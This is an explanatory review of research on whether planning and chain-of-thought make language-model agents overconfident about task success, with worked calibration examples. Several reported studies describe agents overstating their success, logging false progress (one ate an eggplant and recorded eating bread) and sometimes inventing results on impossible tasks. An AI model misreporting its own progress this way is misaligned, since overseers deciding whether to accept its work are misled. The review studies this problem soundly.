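# Does elaborate planning make language model agents overconfident about their own task success?

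## Stated success probabilities and how overconfidence is measured

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor. An agent's stated probability is its answer, in words or numbers, when a user asks how likely it is to complete the task. Stated probabilities tend to be higher than actual success rates. Before acting, many agents also write a plan, which lists the steps they intend to take, or a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text (visible or hidden) that a model produces before its answer. Whether writing this text increases overconfidence depends a good deal on what one measures.

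Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software engineer deciding whether to have a coding agent fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code is written, an agent estimates a 72% chance of success, reasoning that the issue is well defined and the error message points to the problem. Partway through the work, the estimate is 78%. The completed patch fails, even though one reviewing agent gives it a 92% chance of success and another, instructed to look for bugs, gives it 85%.

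One failure is weak evidence against a forecast of 72%, since tasks with a 72% chance of success still fail 28 times in 100. But people and software act on these forecasts, so consistent overestimates lead to bad decisions, including about whether to start a task at all. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts that paid a dollar for a solved coding task and cost a dollar for a failed one. Such a contract makes money on average only if the chance of success is above one half. An agent that states 0.72 when its real rate is 0.40 has reason to accept, but loses an average of 20 cents per contract. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the bad decisions came from errors in those probabilities. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, list other uses for an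 early estimate: deciding how many turns to allow, how much thinking effort to spend, and whether to pass the task to a stronger model.

A success estimate can help decide whether to let the agent continue or hand over to a person during the work, and whether to accept the result afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues sketch a system that automatically accepts patches with high estimates and sends the rest to human reviewers. This would save labour if the estimates were accurate, but estimates that are too high would let broken code through.

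### Task forecasts and answer confidence

Forecasts made at these three moments are called pre-execution, mid-execution and post-execution. Kaddour and colleagues define each as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds on a task, given the information available at that moment. Their pre-execution forecaster has the task description and read-only access to the code, the mid-execution forecaster sees part of the record of the work, and the post-execution forecaster sees the finished patch. Suvarna and colleagues give their pre-execution forecaster only the task description. The forecaster and the worker need not be the same run. Kaddour and colleagues use separate agents built on the same model, so an agent's forecast of "its own" success is strictly a forecast about another agent built on that model.

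Writing a plan gives the agent no new observations, because it opens no new files and runs no tests. If its stated probability of success changes after planning, either the model has inferred something from information it already had, or the text of the plan has shifted the estimate without good reason.

Most research on confidence in language models concerns whether the answer to a single question is right, not whether an agent will succeed at a task. For example, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Both methods measure confidence in an answer that already exists. Confidence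 can also be measured before the model answers, as the "probability that I know", which Kaddour and colleagues took as the starting point for their own definition. They contrast knowing the capital of France with fixing a bug through a sequence of file edits, shell commands and test runs.

Findings about single answers may not carry over to whole tasks. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point out that methods for single questions assume no new information arrives after the prompt, whereas an agent alternates between actions and observations and can look up what it does not know. This should help the agent, but errors can accumulate across steps, and tools and environments add their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues for judging reliability over the whole trajectory, the full record of a run. Hathidara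 (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains agents to report at every step the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, partly because long tasks have many valid paths and "the correct step" is often ill-defined.

Timing is a subtler problem, and an important one for studies of reasoning. If a model reasons enough about a short question before giving its forecast, it can work out the answer first, and the forecast becomes a review of that answer. To prevent this in their single-step coding experiments, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget, the amount of chain of thought a model may produce, to zero. Otherwise a reasoning model could have solved the entire task in its hidden chain of thought. This can't happen in a task that needs many rounds of tool use, because the model cannot write the environment's replies itself. Experiments that vary reasoning on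 single questions are therefore indirect evidence about planning by agents.

### Four measures on ten tasks

Suppose an agent forecasts its success on ten tasks and then attempts them. The invented data below illustrate the measures, with each outcome recorded as 1 for success or 0 for failure.

| Task | Stated probability p | Outcome y | p − y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
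| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.388 |

The overconfidence gap is the simplest measure:

gap = mean stated probability − success rate

The gap here is 0.68 − 0.40 = 0.28. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Barkan, Suvarna and Kaddour, each with colleagues, report this gap, and recent values are large (13 to 41 percentage points for the three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested). Kaddour and colleagues call the success rate the "base rate", but that term is better kept for the share of comparable past tasks that succeeded, which a forecaster could know beforehand.

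The gap lets errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that states 0.9 for everything it fails and 0.1 for everything it completes would have a gap of zero if half the tasks succeeded. Calibration is stricter and asks for agreement at each level of confidence, so that tasks with a forecast of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The standard recipe, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) takes from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues, sorts the forecasts into bins of equal width and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

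ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |mean stated probability in the bin − success rate in the bin|

With ten bins, the invented forecasts fall into three groups. Two of the four tasks forecast at 0.9 succeeded, so those forecasts were 0.40 too high. One of the four tasks at 0.7 succeeded, so those forecasts were 0.45 too high. One of the two tasks at 0.2 succeeded, so those forecasts were 0.30 too low. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the forecasts gives 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.40.

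ECE can never be smaller than the absolute size of the gap. The gap is the same weighted sum without the absolute values: 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.28. Without them, low forecasts partly offset high ones. The two measures are equal in size when no two bins err in opposite directions, which is nearly the case for very overconfident agents. All this assumes that both figures come from the same responses. If a study drops unreadable replies from only one of the calculations, ECE could fall below the gap.

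Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove an equivalent bound by splitting the forecasts by outcome. The gap is then mean confidence on failures minus mean doubt (one minus the forecast) on successes, each weighted by how often that outcome occurs. In the table, mean confidence on the six failures is 0.683 and mean doubt on the four successes is 0.325, so the weighted difference is 0.41 − 0.13, which is again 0.28.

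ECE is unsigned, as Steyvers and colleagues note, so a high value could reflect overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also depends on how the forecasts are binned. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sorts nine predictions into five bins and then into ten, which leaves half the bins empty and some with a single prediction. In the invented table, a single bin would give an ECE of 0.28, the gap between mean forecast and success rate. If the ten forecasts differed slightly and each had its own bin, ECE would be about 0.54. With few tasks, part of any reported ECE is therefore an artefact of the binning. An agent that had said 0.4 for all ten tasks would also have a perfect ECE of zero, even though its forecasts would not distinguish the tasks it completed from those it failed.

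The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

The Brier score in the table is 0.388, and lower is better. The score's main advantage is that an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. If the true chance is q and the agent states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², a form of the identity that Hathidara uses to turn the score into a training reward. For a task with a true chance of 0.4, stating 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 0.9 gives 0.49. The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on what the agent states. It is largest when q is 0.5 and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so a Brier score can improve merely because the agent got better at the tasks.

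Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail, whatever the general level of the numbers. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a plain reading as a share of pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success had the higher forecast + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one success and one failure

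Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 9 of them, 8 are ties, and in 7 the failure has the higher forecast, so AUROC is (9 + 4)/24, or 0.54. Guessing gives 0.5. The treatment of ties deserves a check in any study of agents, because models like round numbers. The formulas printed by Steyvers and colleagues and by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give no credit for a tie, and read literally they would put this agent at 0.375. (Rabanser and colleagues also subtract ECE and the Brier score from 1, so in their results higher is better throughout.)

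AUROC does not depend on the level of confidence. Lowering every forecast in the table by 0.2 leaves AUROC at 0.54 but cuts the gap from 0.28 to 0.08. The agent is then less overconfident but no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The forecaster that says 0.4 every time has a gap and an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.5. It easily beats the agent on the first three measures and is barely behind on AUROC.

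Mid-execution forecasts need extra care because, as Hathidara points out, a step's confidence can rank successes above failures because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or just because the episode is near its end. In recordings from three test environments, a predictor that used only the step's position and the output's length reached AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.86. Comparing attempts at the same task, at the same step, removes most of this effect.

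### Why a change in overconfidence has two parts

A plan can change what an agent says about its chances, and it can change the chances. Since the gap is a difference, the effect of planning on it is a difference as well:

change in gap = change in mean stated probability − change in success rate

Suppose that without a plan an agent states a 0.80 probability of success for each of ten tasks and completes four, so the gap between its stated probability and its success rate is 0.40. With a plan it states 0.90 and completes six, and the gap is 0.30. The agent became more confident but less overconfident, because its stated probability rose by 0.10 while its success rate rose by 0.20. Its Brier score also improved, from 0.40 to 0.33. Overconfidence can also grow with no change in confidence. If the agent had still stated 0.80 with the plan, but a bad plan had led it to complete only three tasks,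 the gap would have grown to 0.50.

Overconfidence is the gap between stated probability and success rate, so a study that finds higher confidence after planning has measured only one of the two terms. Whether planning can also change the success rate depends on how the experiment uses the plan. In their single-step tests, Barkan and colleagues prompted for the forecast and the solution separately. If a plan appeared only in the forecasting prompt of such a design, the success rate would stay the same, and the whole change in the gap would come from the stated probability. If the agent carries out the plan, both can change, so the two designs could well give opposite results.

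Planning could plausibly raise or lower an agent's stated probability of success. A plan describes a route to success and usually omits obstacles such as a test suite that will not run or a library whose interface has changed, so failure may become harder to picture. Psychologists call forecasting from the details of the case at hand the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view. A plan consists almost entirely of details of the case at hand. But writing down the steps may also expose difficulties. "Fix the login error" sounds like one job, but the plan may show that it touches four files and depends on a service the agent cannot reach, and a forecast made after that discovery should be lower. The discovery could also raise the success rate if it leads the agent to look for another route before it starts.

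## How agents forecast their success before, during and after a task

The simplest forecast an agent can give is a percentage, stated before any work and without a plan or chain of thought. Barkan and colleagues collected such forecasts for 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that a model can answer in one reply. They showed a model each problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, and asked it to reply only with a number for the chance that a single attempt would be correct. The model wrote the code in a separate request. Hidden reasoning was off, so no model could solve the problem before giving its number.

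Every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved, even though the prompt included a warning that failing a problem after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the gap between forecast and actual success shrank as general capability rose only among the Claude models. Most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Claude models also improved at this as they became more capable, though most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

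Agents can therefore be overconfident even when they write only a number and no plan, though planning may add to their overconfidence. Overconfidence in an agent that plans is thus not evidence about the effect of planning unless the same agent has also made forecasts without a plan.

### Forecasts after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported issue in a code repository, to see how forecasts change during longer work. They used 499 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, leaving one out because of a technical difficulty. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked for the chance that it would resolve the issue with the calls that remained. When the agent submitted its fix, they asked for the chance that the fix worked.

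They ran ten configurations, five of OpenAI models and five of Claude models, and expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. When an agent finished early, they used its last estimate for all the remaining steps, so the average at every step covers the same tasks and the rise in overconfidence can't be an effect of hard or easy runs dropping out.

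The Sonnet models' forecasts also eventually became worse at separating successes from failures. AUROC rose in the early steps because the models quickly became confident on tasks they would complete. Their confidence also rose on tasks they would fail, though more slowly, and by the later steps AUROC had fallen below its starting value. It recovered for several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on the submitted fix. Most of the OpenAI models improved step by step. From the first step to the forecast after submission, only four of the ten configurations improved significantly.

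The four configurations that used a reasoning model with its reasoning on did no better than the others in overconfidence or AUROC. GPT-5.1 allows the closest comparison, since it ran once with reasoning effort at "none" and once at "medium". With reasoning off, its forecasts after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than its forecasts at the first step, but at medium effort they were not significantly better. Comparing the same model with more and less chain of thought comes close to testing the effect of planning, but the extra text was general reasoning and not specifically a plan. The setting also applied to the whole run, including the coding, so it could have changed the success rate as well as the forecasts.

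### A separate assessor before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues used separate assessors, built on the same models as the agents, to forecast the agents' success. The agents, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Before the work, the assessors had read-only access, because an assessor that could try out a solution might base its estimate on its own half-finished attempt. After the work, they saw the finished patch.

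| Model (success rate) | Forecast | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | After | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | After | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
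| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | After | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

These forecasts are poor. Answering 50% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than the scores in all six rows. Always stating each model's actual success rate would give 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. That gap of about 77 percentage points is close to the maximum of 78 for that success rate.

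Large forecasting errors were also more common for failed tasks than for completed ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of the forecasts for completed tasks were below 0.3.

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that assessors are less well calibrated after the work than before it, and suggest that seeing a proposed solution may harm calibration. Their table supports this conclusion only for GPT, whose gap, ECE and Brier score all got worse. Gemini's all improved, with the gap falling from 0.77 to 0.55. Claude's changed little, with a slightly smaller gap and ECE after the work but a slightly larger Brier score. Each model's success rate is the same for both assessments, so these differences come entirely from the stated probabilities.

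The table gives enough information to estimate the sampling error of each gap. The variance of the forecast errors is the Brier score minus the square of the gap. For GPT before the work, that is 0.33 − 0.35², or about 0.21. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 0.046, which gives a 95% margin of about ±9 points. The other five margins are between 8 and 12 points. All six gaps are clearly above zero, but shifts of 3 or 4 points, like those of Claude and GPT, are weak evidence of any real change. Gemini's fall of 22 points is too large to be explained by chance, though its forecasts started at 99% and had almost no room to rise.

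The paper also claims that forecasts made with less information better distinguish successes from failures. AUROC was higher before the work than after it for all three models, but the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, and no single difference is significant. The text gives intervals for GPT and Claude, but not for Gemini's forecasts before and after the work. If timing made no difference and the three comparisons were independent, all three would still favour the earlier forecast one time in eight.

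They propose that a plausible patch draws attention to its surface and away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The assessor that had not seen a patch put the chance of success at 45%, and said the main risk was that the exact key in the Chromium engine was hard to know without an outside reference. The assessor that saw the patch gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. The explanation fits this case well, but if it held in general, one would expect average confidence to rise when assessors see the patch. It rose by about 4 points for GPT and fell for the other two models.

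### Why confidence falls in one study and rises in the other

Kaddour and colleagues also had assessors judge each run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Put together with the forecasts before and after, the mean stated probabilities look like this. (The "before" values for GPT and Claude are the published gap plus the success rate.)

| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | Success rate |
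|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

During the run, confidence falls for all three models, and Claude's falls so far that Claude becomes underconfident. The authentication example that opens their paper, in which the estimate rose from 72% to 78% partway through, is therefore not typical. Sonnet's confidence in the SWE-bench Verified runs moved the opposite way.

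Good forecasts would show neither trend. If an agent always stated the true chance of success given everything it had seen so far, its forecasts for single tasks would change a good deal, rising when the work went well and falling when it went badly. But across the whole set of tasks these changes would cancel out, and the average forecast would stay close to the success rate throughout. When the average drifts, something other than evidence about the tasks is causing it. If the average starts too high, a fall still narrows the gap between it and the success rate, and for GPT that gap shrank from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.12 at the last.

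The drop in confidence was a poor predictor of which runs would fail. Average confidence on successful runs stayed within 0.05 of average confidence on failed runs throughout. Claude's confidence fell more on runs that succeeded (0.46) than on runs that failed (0.38), and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was the exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent to estimate its success partway through the task, when it could still see its own reasons for each step and presumably its earlier estimates. The other study asked an outside assessor, which had chosen none of the steps it read about. The prompts also differed. Barkan and colleagues told the agent how many tool calls it had used and that 70 was more than the task strictly needed. The other study told the assessor to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found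 the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion. Asking an assessor to look for confusion might well lower its estimate by itself.

The two studies also measured timing differently. Kaddour and colleagues measured it as a share of each run, so every run was still unfinished at 75%, and an assessor might mark down a patch simply for being incomplete. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls and, once a run had finished, carried its last estimate forward. Many of the estimates late in their curves may therefore come from agents that had already decided their work was done.

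The studies also used different benchmarks and model versions, but the model family is unlikely to explain the difference, since Claude models produced the steepest fall in one study and the consistent rise in the other. The wording of the question and the state of the code seem to matter more. Claude's average estimate jumped from 0.17 at the last checkpoint to 0.61 after the work, on the same 100 tasks and with the same success rate. By then the patch was complete, and the prompt asked for a review of it. Settling the matter would require asking both the working agent and an outside assessor the same question at the same steps, which neither study did.

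### Household tasks in a simulator

A third design tests whether it matters who is asked. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models that take images as well as text 100 tasks in a simulated home. The tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several goals, such as eating bread and then lying down. In each round, the model saw a first-person picture and a description of nearby objects, reported on its own progress, and chose an action. Its earlier reports stayed in its history. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all at high reasoning effort.

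Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. As they worked, they lowered their predictions of how much they would complete. This brought the predictions closer to the real outcomes, though most were still too high at the end. Agents that judge their own work can therefore also become less optimistic as they go, so the difference between worker and outside assessor cannot fully explain the earlier conflict.

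At the same time, the models increasingly overestimated their progress so far. Late in the run, their estimates were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easy to judge early on, when the model has usually finished almost nothing, but harder later, when it has to check which requirements it has met and whether the ones it met earlier still hold.

Each model in this study listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that this list was exactly right. A model could therefore be 95% confident that it would complete only one of two goals. This means predicted completion and confidence can move in opposite directions, and to some extent they did. Models predicted less completion as the work went on, but were more confident in their final verdict than in their initial forecast. Part of that increase was justified, because the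 final verdicts were also more accurate for all eight models. Expected calibration error also fell for every model, with the largest drop for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (from 55% to 35%) and the smallest for GPT-6.1 Terra (from 14.4% to 13.7%).

The models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, which suggests how confidence could rise during a task without good reason. One model, told to wash its face and then eat bread, picked up an eggplant and ate it. It recorded progress at both steps, with 99% and 96% confidence, and inferred that it had eaten the bread. Such mistakes affected the models' forecasts of the outcome. When a model left its forecast unchanged, its confidence in that forecast rose on average after a false report of progress, though by less than after a true one. When a model changed its forecast at the moment of a false report, predicted completion rose by 31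 points on average and accuracy fell by 27. An agent that counts steps it has not achieved as progress will grow more confident as it works. This may be part of what happened to Sonnet, although nobody has checked the coding runs for false reports of progress.

The models' forecasts separated successes from failures fairly well. AUROC before the task ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the assessors of SWE-bench Pro patches. The range of tasks probably explains much of this, since waving is obviously easier than a chore with several goals. Hathidara likewise distinguishes the difficulty of a task from the chance that a particular attempt will succeed. In that study, a small model without special training had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.58 when it forecast, step by step, whether its attempt would succeed.

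The simulator also interfered with about half of the runs, for example by making the agent drop an object or by turning the lights back on. An agent could not have predicted at the start when this would happen, but it could have allowed for accidents in general, which forecasts of near-complete success barely do.

### Newer models and longer work

The coding studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show whether newer models judge themselves better. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including more recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Solutions are scored from 0 (no better than the starting point) to 100 (an estimate of the best attainable result), with no pass mark. Agents can test their work on cases supplied with the task, but the final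 score comes from hidden cases.

After each run, the model read the log and forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models forecast too high, by 21 points on average (95% interval 18 to 25). The models also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time. The score fell within the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%. Because the models were forecasting a score, the 21 points are not strictly an overconfidence gap, but they show the same optimism in much newer models and on much longer tasks.

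The overconfidence came mostly from failing to foresee how the work would do on new cases. Solutions scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the supplied ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. In half of the runs, the model named the risk that its work would not generalise, yet its forecasts were as far above the real scores as in the other runs. This is discouraging for the idea that planning might reduce overconfidence by bringing difficulties into the open. However, the runs where the model named the risk may have been the riskier ones, in which case the models could have made some allowance for it that this comparison doesn't show.

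Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks on which leading agents did badly in trials, so even a model with sensible expectations about ordinary engineering work would have forecast too high. The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts, since choosing the one with the highest forecast out of eight recovered 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

Agents' own tests are a likely source of their optimism in coding work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Among stages that followed a failed one, only 24.5% of those ending with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. An agent that becomes much more confident when its own tests pass is therefore relying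 on evidence that barely predicts the outcome. *FeatureArc* does not report how likely agents thought they were to succeed at these stages, so this explanation for their optimism is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Whether the task can be done at all

To forecast its success, an agent must judge both whether the task is possible and whether it will manage to complete it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured the first judgment separately. They took tasks that an agent can complete and made impossible versions of them, for instance by asking the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent built on GPT-5.5, allowed to read but not to act, then stated the probability that the request could be properly completed.

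On terminal tasks, the agent distinguished possible from impossible requests well, with an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.19. On customer-service tasks for a shop, its AUROC was 0.63 and its Brier score was 0.32. Half of the shop tasks were possible, so always answering 50% would have earned a better Brier score of 0.25. Changing the prompts and control software around the same model raised the AUROC on the shop tasks to 0.83 or more.

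These numbers bear on what a plan could reveal in advance. They do not measure overconfidence about success, since an agent can rightly judge a task possible and then fail at it. Some of the obstacles were visible in the request or the initial files. Others, which Chen and colleagues call traps, became visible only when the agent began to act, as when a customer's order turned out to belong to someone else. Even after the researchers had tuned the surrounding software on these same tasks, agents stopped as they should on 44% of the traps in the terminal and 24% of those in the shop. For obstacles visible earlier, the figures were 65% to 97% in the terminal and 67% to 68% in the shop. Careful planning could reveal the earlier obstacles but not the traps, so an agent can allow for traps only by lowering its forecast without knowing what will go wrong.

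Noticing an obstacle also did not guarantee the right response. In an earlier baseline on 64 impossible terminal tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 but gave up for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26.

### No experiment here varies the plan

All of these studies vary either the information available to the forecaster or when it makes its forecast. Some also vary the wording of the prompt. For example, Kaddour and colleagues instruct assessors to look for bugs. None of the studies compares forecasts made after a short plan, a long plan and no plan.

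Comparing across studies doesn't answer the question either. The models on BigCodeBench gave percentages without any reasoning, while the assessors on SWE-bench Pro could explore and deliberate before they answered. But the tasks, models and success rates also differ, and any of these could change the gap. The assessors may also have planned without being asked. The one that gave 72% for the authentication error argued that the fix followed existing patterns in the code, so it already had some idea of what the fix would be. Nobody recorded how often assessors worked out a solution before they answered, or whether those who did gave higher numbers.

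When an agent becomes more confident during a task, it is hard to tell whether its own writing or its observations caused the change. By its fortieth tool call, a Sonnet model that has grown more confident has written a lot about how it means to solve the task, and has also seen forty tool results. A plan written at the start would add only the text. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to hold the observations fixed and vary how much the agent writes before it forecasts its success. Researchers have done this for single questions by varying how much a model reasons before it answers.

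## Whether reasoning before answering raises stated confidence

The closest evidence on elaborate planning comes from experiments that vary how much a model reasons before it reports its confidence. But almost all of them use single questions, which a model can solve before it states its confidence. One older experiment asked agents to plan in the video game Minecraft and found that they were better calibrated with a plan than without one.

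Studies in which models answer single questions disagree. In some, reasoning raised the models' confidence without good reason, and in others it made their confidence more realistic. Some studies vary whether the model writes a chain of thought at all, while others vary the kind of chain, its length, or whether the model states its confidence before or after it.

### Reasoning compared with answering directly

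In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using two prompts. One allowed only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose.

All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Reasoning also improved accuracy, which partly offset the effect of higher confidence on expected calibration error (ECE). ECE got worse for five models (for Llama 3.1 8B it went from 0.11 to 0.28) but improved slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

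A further analysis covered only questions on which a model chose the same option under both prompts. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so any change in calibration must come from the confidence. ECE rose for all seven models, by 0.02 for GPT-4o and by 0.15 for the two Llama models. This is the clearest evidence that a model's reasoning can raise its confidence without improving its answer, though the effect was small for the strongest model.

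Confidence could rise even when the reasoning was wrong. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model wrongly described a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but then correctly chose it as the answer. Its confidence was still about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

Comparisons like this may understate the effect of reasoning, because models told to answer directly often reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. They measured accuracy, but such unrequested reasoning would also shrink a difference in confidence.

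### Reasoning models and longer chains

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models, which have learned to write long chains of reasoning with second thoughts and changes of direction, with ordinary models from the same families. Each model answered questions from six datasets and stated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on it. Their accuracy was almost the same (72% and 73%), so the improvement came from the stated confidence.

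But the ordinary models also reasoned step by step, because every model received the same instructions. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of reasoning chain, and is weak evidence about the effect of having a chain at all. Qwen3 would give the cleanest test, because the same model can run with long thinking on or off. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with thinking on. However, the published scores for Qwen3 with thinking on match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimals on all six datasets. One set is presumably a copy of the other, so the Qwen3 result deserves little weight and the count of 33 is slightly less certain.

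In a second test in the same study, Yoon and colleagues cut each reasoning chain off at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to its full length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. Calibration improved fairly steadily along the chain for the reasoning models but not for the ordinary models, whose Brier scores on one set of factual questions were best before they had reasoned at all. All seven models in the exam study were ordinary models, so the two studies agree on the one type of model they both tested.

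Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested models on problems with many correct solutions, such as listing every timetable that avoids clashes or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. They compared a model's stated confidence with the share of valid solutions it found. Models with short chains of thought typically listed a few solutions and reported high confidence that their lists were complete, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78% in every model family. Long chains reduced this error by at least 18%, and confidence was lower when chains were longer.

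Two of the three comparisons between short and long reasoning chains also change the model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini wrote the short chains, while DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini wrote the long ones. Only Qwen3-8B wrote both, and even with long chains it found just 10% of the valid timetables, with an ECE of 77%. The link between chain length and confidence could also reflect difficulty, since hard problems tend to produce long chains and warrant low confidence. In a more direct test, researchers stopped long chains at set points and asked the models for their answers so far. With more rounds of reflection, the models found more solutions and became less confident.

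### More reasoning compared with less

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied the reasoning budget of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. They took statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the label showing how confident the panel's scientists were in each, and had the model guess the label, from "low" to "very high". As the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), the model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. When the model guessed how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

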